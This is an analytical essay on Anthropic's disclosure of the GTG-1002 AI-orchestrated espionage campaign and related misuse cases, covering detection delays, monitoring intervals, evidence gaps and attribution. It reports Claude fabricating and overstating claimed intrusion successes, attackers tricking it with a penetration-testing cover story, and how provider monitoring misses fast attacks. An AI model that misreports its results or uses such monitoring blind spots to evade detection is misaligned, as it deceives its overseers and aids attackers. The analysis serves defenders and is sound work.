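Technique counts might still separate banned accounts from ordinary ones, a comparison the researchers didn't make. A programmer who builds shopping websites would rarely ask for anything in ATT&CK, so a count of 16 might clearly set an account apart from most of Anthropic's customers. The low correlation of 0.27 shows only that the count is bad at ranking accounts Anthropic has already banned. It may be lower partly because the researchers left out accounts with too little detail. That probably removed many accounts with only one or two techniques, and a narrower range of counts usually weakens a correlation.

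The study also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed. Anthropic found all 832 accounts through its own safeguards and investigators, so the study describes the kinds of misuse that those methods can find. Guru and colleagues observe that the highest-risk actors are not always the loudest or most prolific. This is true of the actors Anthropic caught, but an unknown number of quieter attackers may have gone unnoticed, and they could behave differently.

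Anthropic also scored the accounts. Its automated safeguards helped select them, Claude then graded each actor's technical sophistication from the prompts and tool use, and the company's classifiers contributed to the impact score. A blind spot in those systems could therefore affect both which accounts entered the study and how dangerous they appeared. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk scores during the year.

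They checked one part of the formula by leaving technical sophistication out of the score. The six highest-ranked actors stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 actors had a correlation of 0.96. This makes it unlikely that Claude's grades for sophistication created the high-risk group. They reported no similar check for the points from the classifiers or from the choice of interface.

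Guru and colleagues report that an actor's risk did not differ significantly by whether they used the chat website, the API or Claude Code. This finding is hard to interpret because their formula gives the API and Claude Code more points than chat, since both make it easier to automate an attack. If the totals were still similar, either the interface counts for very little or the chat users earned more points for something else. Using Claude Code is not suspicious in itself. Eighty percent of the banned actors misused it, but so many programmers use it legitimately that the figure means little without a comparison with legitimate users.

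It is also unclear how the study counted GTG-1002. The researchers use "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, but this actor had many accounts. If they combined the evidence from all of them, no single account may have shown all 30 techniques in the resulting profile. The actor could have looked like several much less unusual customers in a system that scored each account separately.

GTG-1002's perfect score has a similar problem. An account can only reach 100 with full marks in all three components, and the threat component includes how clear the actor's intent is. The operators worked to obscure their intent, and for a while they succeeded. Full marks for clarity must therefore reflect what Anthropic's investigators learned during or after the ten-day investigation. The same traffic would probably have scored lower on the day of the first alert, but nobody has published what that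 score would have been.

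## How late did detection come?

Anthropic's first alert came in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's full report contains no start date for the attack, so a reader cannot work out from it how long the group had been active by then. Logan Graham supplied part of the answer three months later. In his prepared statement for the December hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed, he said that Anthropic detected the campaign "within 2 weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity". (The printed transcript of his spoken testimony garbles this sentence.)

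The delay has four parts, which matter to different people. Organisations that the group has not yet broken into depend on the provider to flag the activity and ban the accounts quickly. Existing victims need a warning, and most other defenders hear nothing until the provider publishes.

| Interval | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action to first flag | At most two weeks, counted from the first confirmed attack | Both exact dates, and any earlier activity |
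| First flag to bans | Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, over ten days | The dates of the first and last bans |
| First flag to victim notification | Anthropic notified affected organisations during the same ten days | When each one heard, and how many did |
| First flag to public disclosure | About two months, ending on 13 November 2025 | Why Anthropic chose that date |

### At most two weeks, from a late starting point

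Graham said "within" two weeks, so the delay could have been only a few days. But he counted from the first "confirmed" attack, meaning the first action that Anthropic could identify as one, so the group may have been active for longer. His count would leave out earlier scanning that looked like ordinary testing, and anything done through accounts that Anthropic never linked to the group. If the alert came on 15 September, the first confirmed attack happened no earlier than 1 September.

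The group certainly started preparing earlier. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein describes building the framework as the hardest part of the system and says the group appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday during the operation. Neither Klein nor Graham has named the holiday, and China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and 1 October. Klein may have meant 3 September, when China commemorated the end of the Second World War. Otherwise, the activity he had in mind must have extended well beyond the few weeks that Graham's statement implies.

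Klein's interviews, including those with the Wall Street Journal and VentureBeat, don't establish how long the campaign ran before Anthropic detected it. VentureBeat writes that campaigns that once took three to six months now took 24 to 48 hours, but it gives no source for that figure. The figure might describe the attack on a single target, but it can hardly describe the whole campaign, since Claude kept its context over several days.

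At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham did not dispute the number and pointed to the group's efforts to disguise itself and its work. Those efforts explain why the attack was hard to recognise, but not what changed when Anthropic did recognise it. Graham also did not estimate how much sooner the company would catch a similar attack now.

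According to Graham, one of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged the activity first and triggered an immediate human investigation. He did not say which system it was. Anthropic's detection systems include classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise known malicious material. Most of the delay before the investigation therefore probably came from the systems not raising an alert sooner, rather than from people being slow to read one.

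### The ten days after the alert, and the next seven weeks

Anthropic may have notified victims at different times, from the first of the ten days to the last. The full report says that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate". The company may not have notified some of the roughly 30 targets at all, perhaps because the attacks on them had failed.

Victims also need time to act on a warning. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited figures Verizon published in 2025 on vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of a network. Organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of these vulnerabilities, and the median fix took 32 days, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record. An organisation that learns of a spy in its network would presumably act faster, but it would still have to find every hidden login and replace every stolen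 password.

Anthropic went public 59 days after 15 September and seven weeks after the ten-day investigation ended. In the meantime it took steps to share technical indicators of the attack with partners, including other AI developers. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic did not want to give these indicators to the general public. Companies outside the sharing agreements therefore could not look for the same pattern in their own records until November, and then had to do so without the indicators. This last delay probably did less damage than the earlier ones, because Anthropic had already closed the accounts it knew about.

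### What the group had achieved

Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of how late detection came. A provider that takes two weeks to notice a group scanning public websites may prevent more harm than one that takes a day to notice a completed theft. Researchers who test monitoring systems therefore sometimes count the harmful steps, rather than the hours, before the first flag.

Detection came too late to prevent harm to several victims. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that as many as four intrusions succeeded before Anthropic blocked the accounts, and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some cases. Anthropic said the hackers did not successfully breach the US government. The apparent handovers to other teams came after intrusions had already met their intelligence goals, so a ban at that point could not prevent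 the first round of spying.

It is unclear how many of the four intrusions happened before the first alert. The Wall Street Journal's count covers the period until the bans, which may have come up to ten days later. If one happened on the sixth day of the investigation, the response was slow, whether or not detection was late.

Graham said that most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic's detection doesn't explain all of those failures. Some networks presumably withstood the attack, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic has not published how many attacks were still under way when it closed the accounts, so outsiders can't judge what the bans prevented.

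Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude let one human operator do the work of a ten-person team. If that is right, each operator could do about 20 person-weeks of hacking during a two-week delay.

### Three to ten hours from scan to theft

Added together, the two timed examples in Anthropic's report give a rough idea of how fast an intrusion could run.

| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's review | Total |
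|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1 h 2 min to 4 h 10 min |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 2 h 5 min to 6 h 20 min |
| Both | 3–10 hours | 7–30 minutes | 3 h 7 min to 10 h 30 min |

The sum is only an illustration, because the examples may concern different victims and there is a gap between them. The first ends with Claude listing the services inside a network, and the second begins with Claude logging in with credentials it has already stolen. Anthropic doesn't say how long stealing those credentials or moving between machines took.

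The operators' working hours would have added more delay. Klein said that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so if Claude finished a task at seven on a Friday evening, the results could have waited 62 hours for approval.

But some of the damage comes before the end of the sequence. In the database example, Claude downloads the complete results to a "local system", then sorts them and asks the operator to approve what to take. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before anybody approved the theft.

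Suppose a provider reviews each account every *T* hours and always recognises an attack in progress. If an attack starts at a random moment between two reviews and lasts *L* hours, the chance that a review falls during the attack is *L*/*T*, or 100 percent if *L* is longer than *T*.

| Review | Average wait for a review | Chance of catching a 3 h 7 min attack in progress | Chance of catching a 10 h 30 min attack in progress |
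|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 13% | 44% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2% | 6% |

Daily review would usually find the attack after the theft, and weekly review almost always would. Hourly review does well partly because of the assumption that the reviewer recognises the attack. That is generous, because after an hour Claude might only have scanned some servers, as it would for an honest tester. The table also leaves out the time needed to respond. If investigators need four hours to confirm the attack and close the account, even flagging it instantly wouldn't stop the shorter attack, and daily review would stop the longer one only 27 percent of the time.

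Human hackers could also move too fast for a daily review. Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* cites 2023 data from the security company CrowdStrike, in which intruders took an average of 79 minutes after first gaining access to start moving to other systems on the network. The fastest took about seven minutes.

Lee, who heads research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, considers two weeks fast for detecting such a complicated attack but slow compared with the attack itself. His main point holds, although he overstates the gap. He relies on the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a month before the hearing, and he credits the attackers with continuous access, although they kept office hours. Two weeks still contain ten working days, or 90 hours at nine hours a day. That is enough time for eight of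 the longer sequences one after another, or 28 of the shorter ones, and the group attacked several targets at once.

More frequent reviews alone would probably not have helped much, because Anthropic's classifiers already worked in real time. If the delay was near two weeks, even a weekly review would have caught the group sooner, provided the reviewer could recognise the attack. The early evidence was probably too ambiguous, or too scattered across accounts, for the systems that examined it to identify an attack from it.

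### Ban at once, or keep watching?

When an alert turns out to be real, the provider can close the account immediately or leave it open for a while to learn more about the attackers.

The main reason to ban the attackers' accounts immediately, instead of watching them, is that the attack is still going on. The campaign had up to four successful intrusions over at most 24 days (two weeks before the alert and ten days after it), or about one every six days. At that rate, one or two more organisations would have lost data if the provider had watched for ten days without banning anyone, and probably more if the campaign was shorter. This is a crude estimate from very few cases, but waiting would clearly have done some harm. The provider would also be knowingly running the model that carries out the break-ins.

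The argument for watching attackers before banning them is that a ban reveals they have been detected. GTG-1002 used many accounts, and closing one could have warned the operators to abandon the others before Anthropic had found them. Anthropic might then never have learned which targets those accounts were attacking. The group could also have moved to another company's model, or to one running on its own computers. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect these attackers because they had to use its systems. Representative Andrew Ogles, who chaired the hearing, worried that such groups study how a company catches them to do better next time. They may learn a good deal about this from a ban that comes seconds after a particular request.

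But investigators can learn much of what they need without leaving the account open. If Anthropic has kept the transcripts, it can study them after a ban, search them for victims' names and compare them with other accounts. Old records would also show the office hours and lunch breaks that pointed to China. Continuing to watch the account only adds information about what the attackers do next. This may expose an unknown account or a new target, but leaving the account open becomes harder to justify once investigators have followed up the links in their existing records.

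Anthropic says it banned accounts "as they were identified", which suggests that it mostly chose to act quickly. The ten days may be the time it took to find all the accounts. The company has not said whether it ever left one open on purpose, or how sure it had to be before it counted an account as identified.

Whether a provider should stop an attack or keep watching it depends on how far the attack has got. Once a session is operating inside a victim's network, the provider should stop it immediately, since extracting a database might take only two hours and further observation is unlikely to justify another theft. The provider can watch for longer if an account has only scanned systems open to the internet, especially if it could lead to other accounts. Somebody still has to follow it closely, because in Anthropic's first example getting from scanning to a foothold could take about an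 hour.

The attackers' requests often contain the target's name or address, so the provider can warn the organisation before it knows who is attacking or how many accounts they have. A victim that suddenly changes its passwords may alert the intruders just as a ban would, which is a good reason to send the warning and close the account at the same time.

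## What could Anthropic not see, and what can outsiders check?

Anthropic could warn an organisation only if it recognised that organisation in Claude's traffic. In its full report, Anthropic acknowledges that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", but claims that the case probably reflects how attackers use the most advanced models in general. Anthropic can't confirm this from its own records, because other companies hold the evidence about their own models.

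### Outside the transcripts

The attackers' framework is the largest gap in what Anthropic could see. Anthropic describes it in some detail, and could have inferred much of this from its own records. For example, if thirty sessions open with instructions that differ only in the target's name, a program probably wrote them. If one session starts with results from another, something must have carried them over. But these records only show what the framework sent to Claude. An investigator would still have to guess how it chose the next task and what work, if any, it did without Claude.

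Some of Anthropic's public statements go further. Jacob Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers ran their attacks "literally with the click of a button", and he described the same button to CyberScoop. A button on the attackers' screen would not normally show up in a request to Claude. Klein may have been speaking loosely. The group may also have used Claude Code to write parts of the framework, though Anthropic hasn't said whether it did. If so, Anthropic would have seen some of the framework's code, and this gap would be much smaller.

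People also worked outside the sessions. Connecting Claude to the group's hacking tools took planning and programming skill, as CyberScoop points out, and somebody had to keep the servers running. The full report gives the length of the operators' reviews in minutes but doesn't explain how they were timed. Presumably Anthropic measured the time between Claude's findings and the next instruction. The operators could have spent a ten-minute gap reading carefully, discussing the findings, or doing something unrelated.

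The group may have used other models, for instance to check Claude's findings or to read files it did not want to send to an American company. Anthropic would then have seen only a pause in its records. Other AI developers could have used the indicators Anthropic shared to look for the group. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified beside Logan Graham in December, referred to "the attack described by Anthropic", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript. His wording doesn't show whether Google found anything in its own records.

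Anthropic sees a victim's network only through the results of the attackers' tools, so it can't tell whether a security team later noticed a stolen login and changed the password. It also can't easily tell a real server from a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders.

Anthropic probably knows least about what happened after the group handed its access to other teams, which could have used ordinary tools and never sent Claude a request. Its evidence for the handovers presumably comes from the files and instructions that passed through Claude, and Anthropic says only that this evidence "suggests" they took place. Anthropic also can't tell from its own records whether the spying ended when it closed the accounts.

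### When Claude reported a success

Claude's false claims were a problem for the attackers, who had to check them, and later for Anthropic's investigators, who read the same claims in the records.

If Claude writes in its notes that an administrator's password works on a database server, how much this proves depends on what else the records contain.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
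|---|---|---|
| Claude's statement that the password works | Claude made the claim | Claude may have exaggerated or invented it |
| A tool result showing a successful login | Some machine accepted the password | The tool may have misreported, or the machine may be a decoy |
| Database records that Claude read | Somebody's data reached the model | The data may be public, fake or from another source |
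| The victim's own login and transfer records | Someone broke into that network | The records may be incomplete, and may not show that an AI was involved |

The second row is much stronger than the first, because the attackers' tools produce the results and Claude only reads them. A false claim will often stand out because no tool result supports it, which is probably how Anthropic identified some of the fabrications. The operators' reactions may have helped too. In Klein's paraphrase to The Wall Street Journal, one operator told Claude that something didn't look right and asked whether it was sure.

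False claims could also spread between sessions. An instance could read in an earlier session's notes that a password worked, with little to indicate that this was false. If ten sessions mention the same password, an investigator may still have only one piece of evidence, or none, and has to trace each claim back to the original tool result.

The investigators also used Claude in their analysis. Claude had overstated its findings to the attackers, so it could have done the same to the investigators. The investigators could check its conclusions against the transcripts, but Anthropic has not described how they did so.

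Errors in the other direction, where Anthropic could miss a successful theft, are harder to find. Claude might report that a password failed, and an operator might then notice a typo and log in by hand. A tool might also save a stolen database without sending any of it to Claude.

Anthropic says that its investigation "validated" a handful of intrusions, without defining the word. If victims confirmed them, the intrusions are well established, though there may have been others. If investigators relied on tool results alone, one or two of the successes might not be real. In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent, based on a handful out of 30 targets. He suggests that either the victims' defences worked or the AI had serious limitations. The rate could also look low because Anthropic could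 not confirm every success.

A victim could settle much of this by checking its own records to see whether the hidden account exists, how long the intruders stayed, how much data they took, and whether anyone else later used the same access. Finding no trace of a login that Claude had reported would also be useful, especially if the records were complete.

But a victim would have trouble showing that Claude did the work. Toby Lewis, head of threat analysis at the security company Darktrace, explains in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) that code behaves the same inside a victim's network whether an AI or a person wrote it. The best evidence would combine Anthropic's transcripts with the victim's logs. If Claude requests a command at 14:03:10 and the victim's server records that command a second later, the two records together show who issued it and what it did. Outsiders can't make this comparison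 because Anthropic has released neither the transcripts nor the victims' names.

Anthropic had a broader view of the campaign than an ordinary company would, since it could compare many targets. But an ordinary company has to find only the intrusion into its own network, and it has records that Anthropic never receives. These differences help answer a question raised in SecureWorld, which describes Anthropic as having far deeper visibility than a typical company. It quotes Vineeta Sangaraju, an engineer at the security firm Black Duck, who asks how ordinary companies could spot such an attack if Anthropic needed more than a week to piece it together.

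### How could Anthropic estimate Claude's share of the work?

To say that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, Anthropic needed some idea of the total, which its accounts define differently. The full report refers to "all tactical work", Anthropic's announcement refers to the campaign, and Graham's spoken testimony refers to the work that previously required humans.

His prepared statement is more specific. In it, he gives the percentages as shares of the campaign's tasks, and describes the remaining 10 to 20 percent as tasks in which people reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models. This suggests that Anthropic could have made the estimate from the sessions alone, by counting what Claude did and the human reviews and instructions visible there. The total would then exclude any human work that left no trace in the sessions.

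The missing work could change the result a great deal. Suppose that Claude worked for 85 hours and that Anthropic could see 15 hours of human work, so Claude's apparent share is 85 percent. If people also spent *u* hours on work that Anthropic could not see, Claude's actual share is

85 / (100 + *u*).

With 50 unseen hours, this comes to about 57 percent. With more than 70, Claude did less than half of the work.

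The framework probably accounts for many of those hours, since Klein called it the hardest part of the system. But the group could reuse it. If it took 300 hours to build and was used on 30 targets, it added ten hours of human work per target. If Claude also did 85 hours of work on each target and humans visibly did 15, Claude's share would still be 77 percent. Anthropic's figure could therefore be roughly right for a long campaign even if it leaves out the work of building the framework, but it would be much too high for the first few targets.

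Counting tasks also doesn't measure how much skill each one required. If Claude scans 900 servers and an operator makes 100 decisions, Claude has done 90 percent of the tasks, even if the decisions required most of the skill.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack. But in a post that CyberScoop quotes, she wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. Anthropic's count of four to six critical decisions per campaign doesn't include every time someone had to correct Claude.

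Anthropic could answer some of her questions from its own records. For example, it could publish the share of Claude's password claims that the tool results contradicted. This would give outsiders a measure of reliability without identifying any victim.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. Anthropic can't tell from its records, because they contain no comparable campaign in which people attacked the same targets without Claude.

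### The missing indicators

Most of the criticism from security researchers in November 2025 was that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as IP addresses or file hashes, that defenders use to look for an intrusion. Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. In another post, quoted by BleepingComputer, he suspected that Anthropic had left indicators out to avoid being "called out".

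A security specialist who writes as djnn made the most detailed complaint. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, djnn expected domain names, file hashes, details of the attackers' tools and a list of their techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK format. These would have let others search their own networks and check the report. Djnn also asked how a company's response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent. Lewis's comments suggest that the team may not be able to, even with good indicators.

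A model provider does not have all of this material. Anthropic would not normally receive a copy of a program that the attackers ran on a victim's machine unless Claude had written it or a tool had returned it. But it would have the internet addresses that connected to the group's accounts. The full report also describes exploits that made a victim's server contact a machine the attackers were listening on, to prove that they had worked. Claude wrote these exploits, so Anthropic may well have the addresses of those machines. A victim could search its records for these addresses.

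Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic did share indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. BleepingComputer asked for technical information but received no answer.

Klein's reply makes Beaumont's suspicion less convincing. If Anthropic had no real indicators, it took a considerable risk by saying it had shared them with competitors and security specialists who could contradict it. But the reply doesn't help an outsider judge how good the indicators are.

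Later publications supplied some of what djnn wanted. MITRE listed the attack techniques, and Anthropic's researchers added detail on the techniques and software in June 2026. Neither gave the domain names or file hashes that would let another organisation search for the group.

Companies can have good reasons to keep indicators private. Attackers can learn from a public list what to change, and some entries might identify a victim. But security companies often publish such lists. About a month before Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Volexity reported on a group that it believed was using language models, and included indicators. Volexity's problem was the opposite of Anthropic's, because it had traces of the attacks but had to infer the use of AI from the group's odd decisions and fast pace.

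Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using the report to scare people into regulating open-source models. Even if he was right about Anthropic's motives, the intrusions could still have happened as described.

### The evidence for attribution

The full report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving any evidence. The Stack quoted a consultant who writes as Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicator or "attribution hint". Anthropic has since described three kinds of evidence for the attribution.

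Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors. Graham mentioned technical evidence from the network that the group used to disguise its connections. This may be the strongest evidence, because a distinctive server can link two operations. It would be weaker if other groups used the same servers, and Anthropic has not identified any of the servers. The accounts may be weak evidence of who was behind them, since attackers can use stolen keys or buy access through resellers.

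The second kind of evidence is the choice of targets. Klein said the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want, and Graham said they aligned with known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. The published categories are too broad to test this, because many governments would like information from large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and foreign ministries. A list of the actual targets might be much more revealing.

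The third is the operators' schedule, which followed Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and a holiday. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia keep the same time as China, so office hours alone do not identify one country. The holiday could narrow the list if Anthropic named it. Even a perfect match would only suggest where the operators worked, not who employed them.

Together these clues make a plausible case, and Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't discuss. But Anthropic has described kinds of evidence without releasing the evidence itself, so other researchers can't test whether its "high confidence" is justified. MITRE more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

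China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and that the United States uses cybersecurity to slander China. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, the foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence. A government accused of spying would probably deny it whether or not it was guilty, but security researchers made a similar complaint about the missing evidence.

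Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude. She told CyberScoop that she would have expected the group to build something in-house, where no American company could watch, and concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen. In his prepared statement, Graham explained the choice more simply, saying the group used an American model because American models were the best available. Saade's theory also fits poorly with the group's efforts to hide its connections and deceive Claude. She may be right that a spy agency would worry about being watched, but it might underestimate that risk or accept it to get a better tool.

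### Who has confirmed the account?

The day after the announcement, Bell listed what would strengthen it: indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from affected organisations, government corroboration, validation by other security researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic had detected and handled the attack. Graham later provided some of that detail in his testimony. But no victim, government agency or outside security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence.

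A statement from even one victim would help considerably if it were based on the victim's own records. A company's announcement that Anthropic had warned it would confirm the warning but not the break-in. Victims may have legal or commercial reasons to say nothing, so their silence is weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

Another firm could confirm part of the campaign by finding matching traces. Suppose Anthropic gives a security company the address of one of the attackers' servers, and the company finds that a customer's network contacted that server in September 2025. The match would be independent evidence because the customer's records did not come from Anthropic. A match in another AI developer's records could also show that the group used other models.

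A government finding would be the strongest evidence on attribution if it drew on intelligence that Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic says it coordinated with the authorities, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the authorities agreed with its conclusions. In its letter asking the company to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described the campaign "according to Anthropic's November 2025 report". At the hearing, Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when attackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics.

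Graham testified under oath, which gives his account more weight than a company blog post, but he was still relaying Anthropic's findings. Some members of Congress went beyond that account. Representative Seth Magaziner, for example, called the campaign an attack on US organisations, whereas Graham's prepared statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may be American, but outsiders could not check without a list of targets.

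Mistakes are also hard to catch when everyone depends on one source. In his column, Bell asks how the group paid for thousands of requests per second, the figure that Anthropic had to correct. He had no records of his own to check it against.

Entries in public catalogues make the case easier to find and compare with others, but they don't add independent evidence. Every technique in MITRE's entry cites the same single reference and follows Anthropic's account. Malpedia, a malware library hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, attaches the GTG-1002 label to Anthropic's November 2025 report.

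Cataloguing can add details that the original lacks. MITRE files the group's servers under "Compromise Infrastructure", a category for machines that attackers have taken over. Anthropic's report mentions only "dedicated penetration testing systems", which the group could just as well have rented or owned. A reader comparing the two might think that MITRE had discovered where the servers came from.

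Victims could confirm the break-ins in Anthropic's account, and a government or another security firm might establish who was responsible. Somebody independent would have to read the transcripts to check Claude's share of the work or how often it made things up. Anthropic could let an outside auditor do this in confidence and publish only the method and the totals. The auditor could not count human work done outside Claude, but could explain what Claude's reported 80 to 90 percent share is a percentage of.

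## What do Anthropic's other misuse cases show about signals, delays and blind spots?

Outsiders can't read the GTG-1002 transcripts, but they can compare the case with others Anthropic has described. The company published one collection of cases in August 2025, a few weeks before it discovered GTG-1002, and a larger one a year later. Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, that the second collection came out on 10 September 2026 and documents eight months of malicious use.

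### Seventeen victims in a month

Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) begins with a criminal the company calls GTG-2002. In this earlier case, a person still directed the intrusions closely, setting the goals and supplying preferred methods. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems, extracted passwords, and helped decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

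GTG-2002 used much the same cover story as GTG-1002. The criminal claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and wrote this into a CLAUDE.md file, which holds a user's standing instructions for Claude Code. The file also contained attack methods and rules for choosing targets. Anthropic says the file provided context for every interaction, so the company must have received its contents many times. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary from the case, which lists the main focus as a "security assessment" and, on the next line, the ultimate goal as showing complete control of the victim's systems for extortion. If the real sessions resembled this summary, they contained much plainer evidence of intent than Anthropic has described for GTG-1002.

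Even so, no automated system seems to have flagged the attack. Anthropic discloses how it found the criminal only indirectly, in its description of a different case, where it says that "like with the first case" it identified the actor through "ad hoc threat hunting". The "first case" is presumably GTG-2002, which opens the report. Ad hoc threat hunting means that investigators looked for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert. Afterwards Anthropic started work on a classifier for this kind of activity, and on a second detection method so that its standard enforcement process would capture similar behaviour. This suggests that the standard process had missed the original attack.

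An automated system flagged GTG-1002, and the new measures may have helped to catch it, but Anthropic's two August accounts differ on how far along the work was. Anthropic wrote in the full report that it "began developing" the classifier, but in the shorter announcement that it had already developed it.

The delay in the extortion case is impossible to calculate. Anthropic later dated its findings to June 2025, but The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July. The month in which the criminal attacked 17 organisations could have ended in June, in July, or just before publication in late August. Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but by then the criminal had been attacking a new organisation about every two days.

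### From nine months to no prompts at all

The other intruder Anthropic found by threat hunting was a Chinese actor who had used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign in Vietnam. Anthropic says the actor appears to have compromised telecommunications providers and government databases. If the actor used Claude from the beginning, Anthropic took about nine months to notice the actor.

At the other extreme, Anthropic stopped a North Korean group before it sent any prompts. The group created four accounts on 22 October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated systems immediately banned two of the accounts, and the group abandoned the other two. Such fast detection depended on the group reusing infrastructure that others had already identified, whereas GTG-1002 took trouble to disguise its connections.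 The bans also did little to the wider North Korean campaign, which went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites.

Anthropic used Clio, a tool that analyses usage automatically while protecting users' privacy, to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic thinks this may mean somebody was already using the malware, although the developer could also have uploaded it to test whether antivirus programs recognised it. Either way, the code had left Anthropic's systems long before a daily review would have reached it.

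### Five intruders in 2026

The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five intruders at length. As far as Anthropic found, none of them used its newest models. GTG-20006 is an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia. GTG-50014 is a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from attacking hotel booking platforms to attacking AI companies, and GTG-50029 is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks.

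| Actor | What exposed it | How long it operated | First harm | Also not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Not stated | Not stated | Order not given; the group took mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from one agency | Whether Microsoft's July 2026 report on the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks played a part |
| GTG-50014 | Not stated | Total not stated; about three weeks on one stolen key | Theft of login credentials, which supplied most of one operator's break-ins | Who put an end to the use of that key |
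| GTG-10007 | Not stated | At least a month | Order not given; the group took student records from an education company | How many accounts the group had |
| GTG-50020 | Not stated | Total not stated; about four days for its attacks on some thirty AI companies | Theft of about 26 gigabytes from one victim | Whether its own account had attracted attention before it switched to stolen keys |
| GTG-50029 | Not stated | About a month on stolen keys, in spring 2026 | Break-ins at websites, at least four of them through one previously undocumented flaw | Whether Anthropic or the owners of the keys noticed first |

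The second column is disappointing, especially since Anthropic names a source for every case in the same report's chapter on political influence operations. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may not want intruders to learn which check caught them. Without a start date and the date of the first alert, outsiders can't calculate the detection delay for any of the five, so GTG-1002 remains the only one of these intrusions with a published limit on the delay.

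The chapter does contain better evidence on speed. One ShinyHunters break-in went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another went from first access to bulk theft in hours. Each of these timings describes a single break-in, whereas the similar estimate of three to ten hours for GTG-1002 came from adding two separate examples together.

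Anthropic also describes some activity it could recognise once it looked. A group called GTG-10007 used Claude with a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code, to search for flaws in security products. Anthropic counted thousands of decompiler calls, often back to back, but a legitimate security researcher would produce the same pattern. The stronger evidence came from the group's separate attempts to exploit the same kinds of products on several governments' networks. Someone had to connect the two to see that the group was using the research for an attack.

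GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Each new version is an unfamiliar file to a victim's security software, but Anthropic could see the requests to change the malware. This is one of the few points where a provider is clearly better placed than the victim.

Anthropic probably saw little of the stolen material. GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data. At about four characters per token, even 100 gigabytes of plain text would be about 25 billion tokens, so Claude more likely wrote programs to sort the files than read them all. In that case, Anthropic would know most of the files only by name, if at all. Anthropic is also careful not to present the attackers' statements as fact. For example, it reports that the ShinyHunters operators "claimed" they could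 control electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes, but does not confirm that they could.

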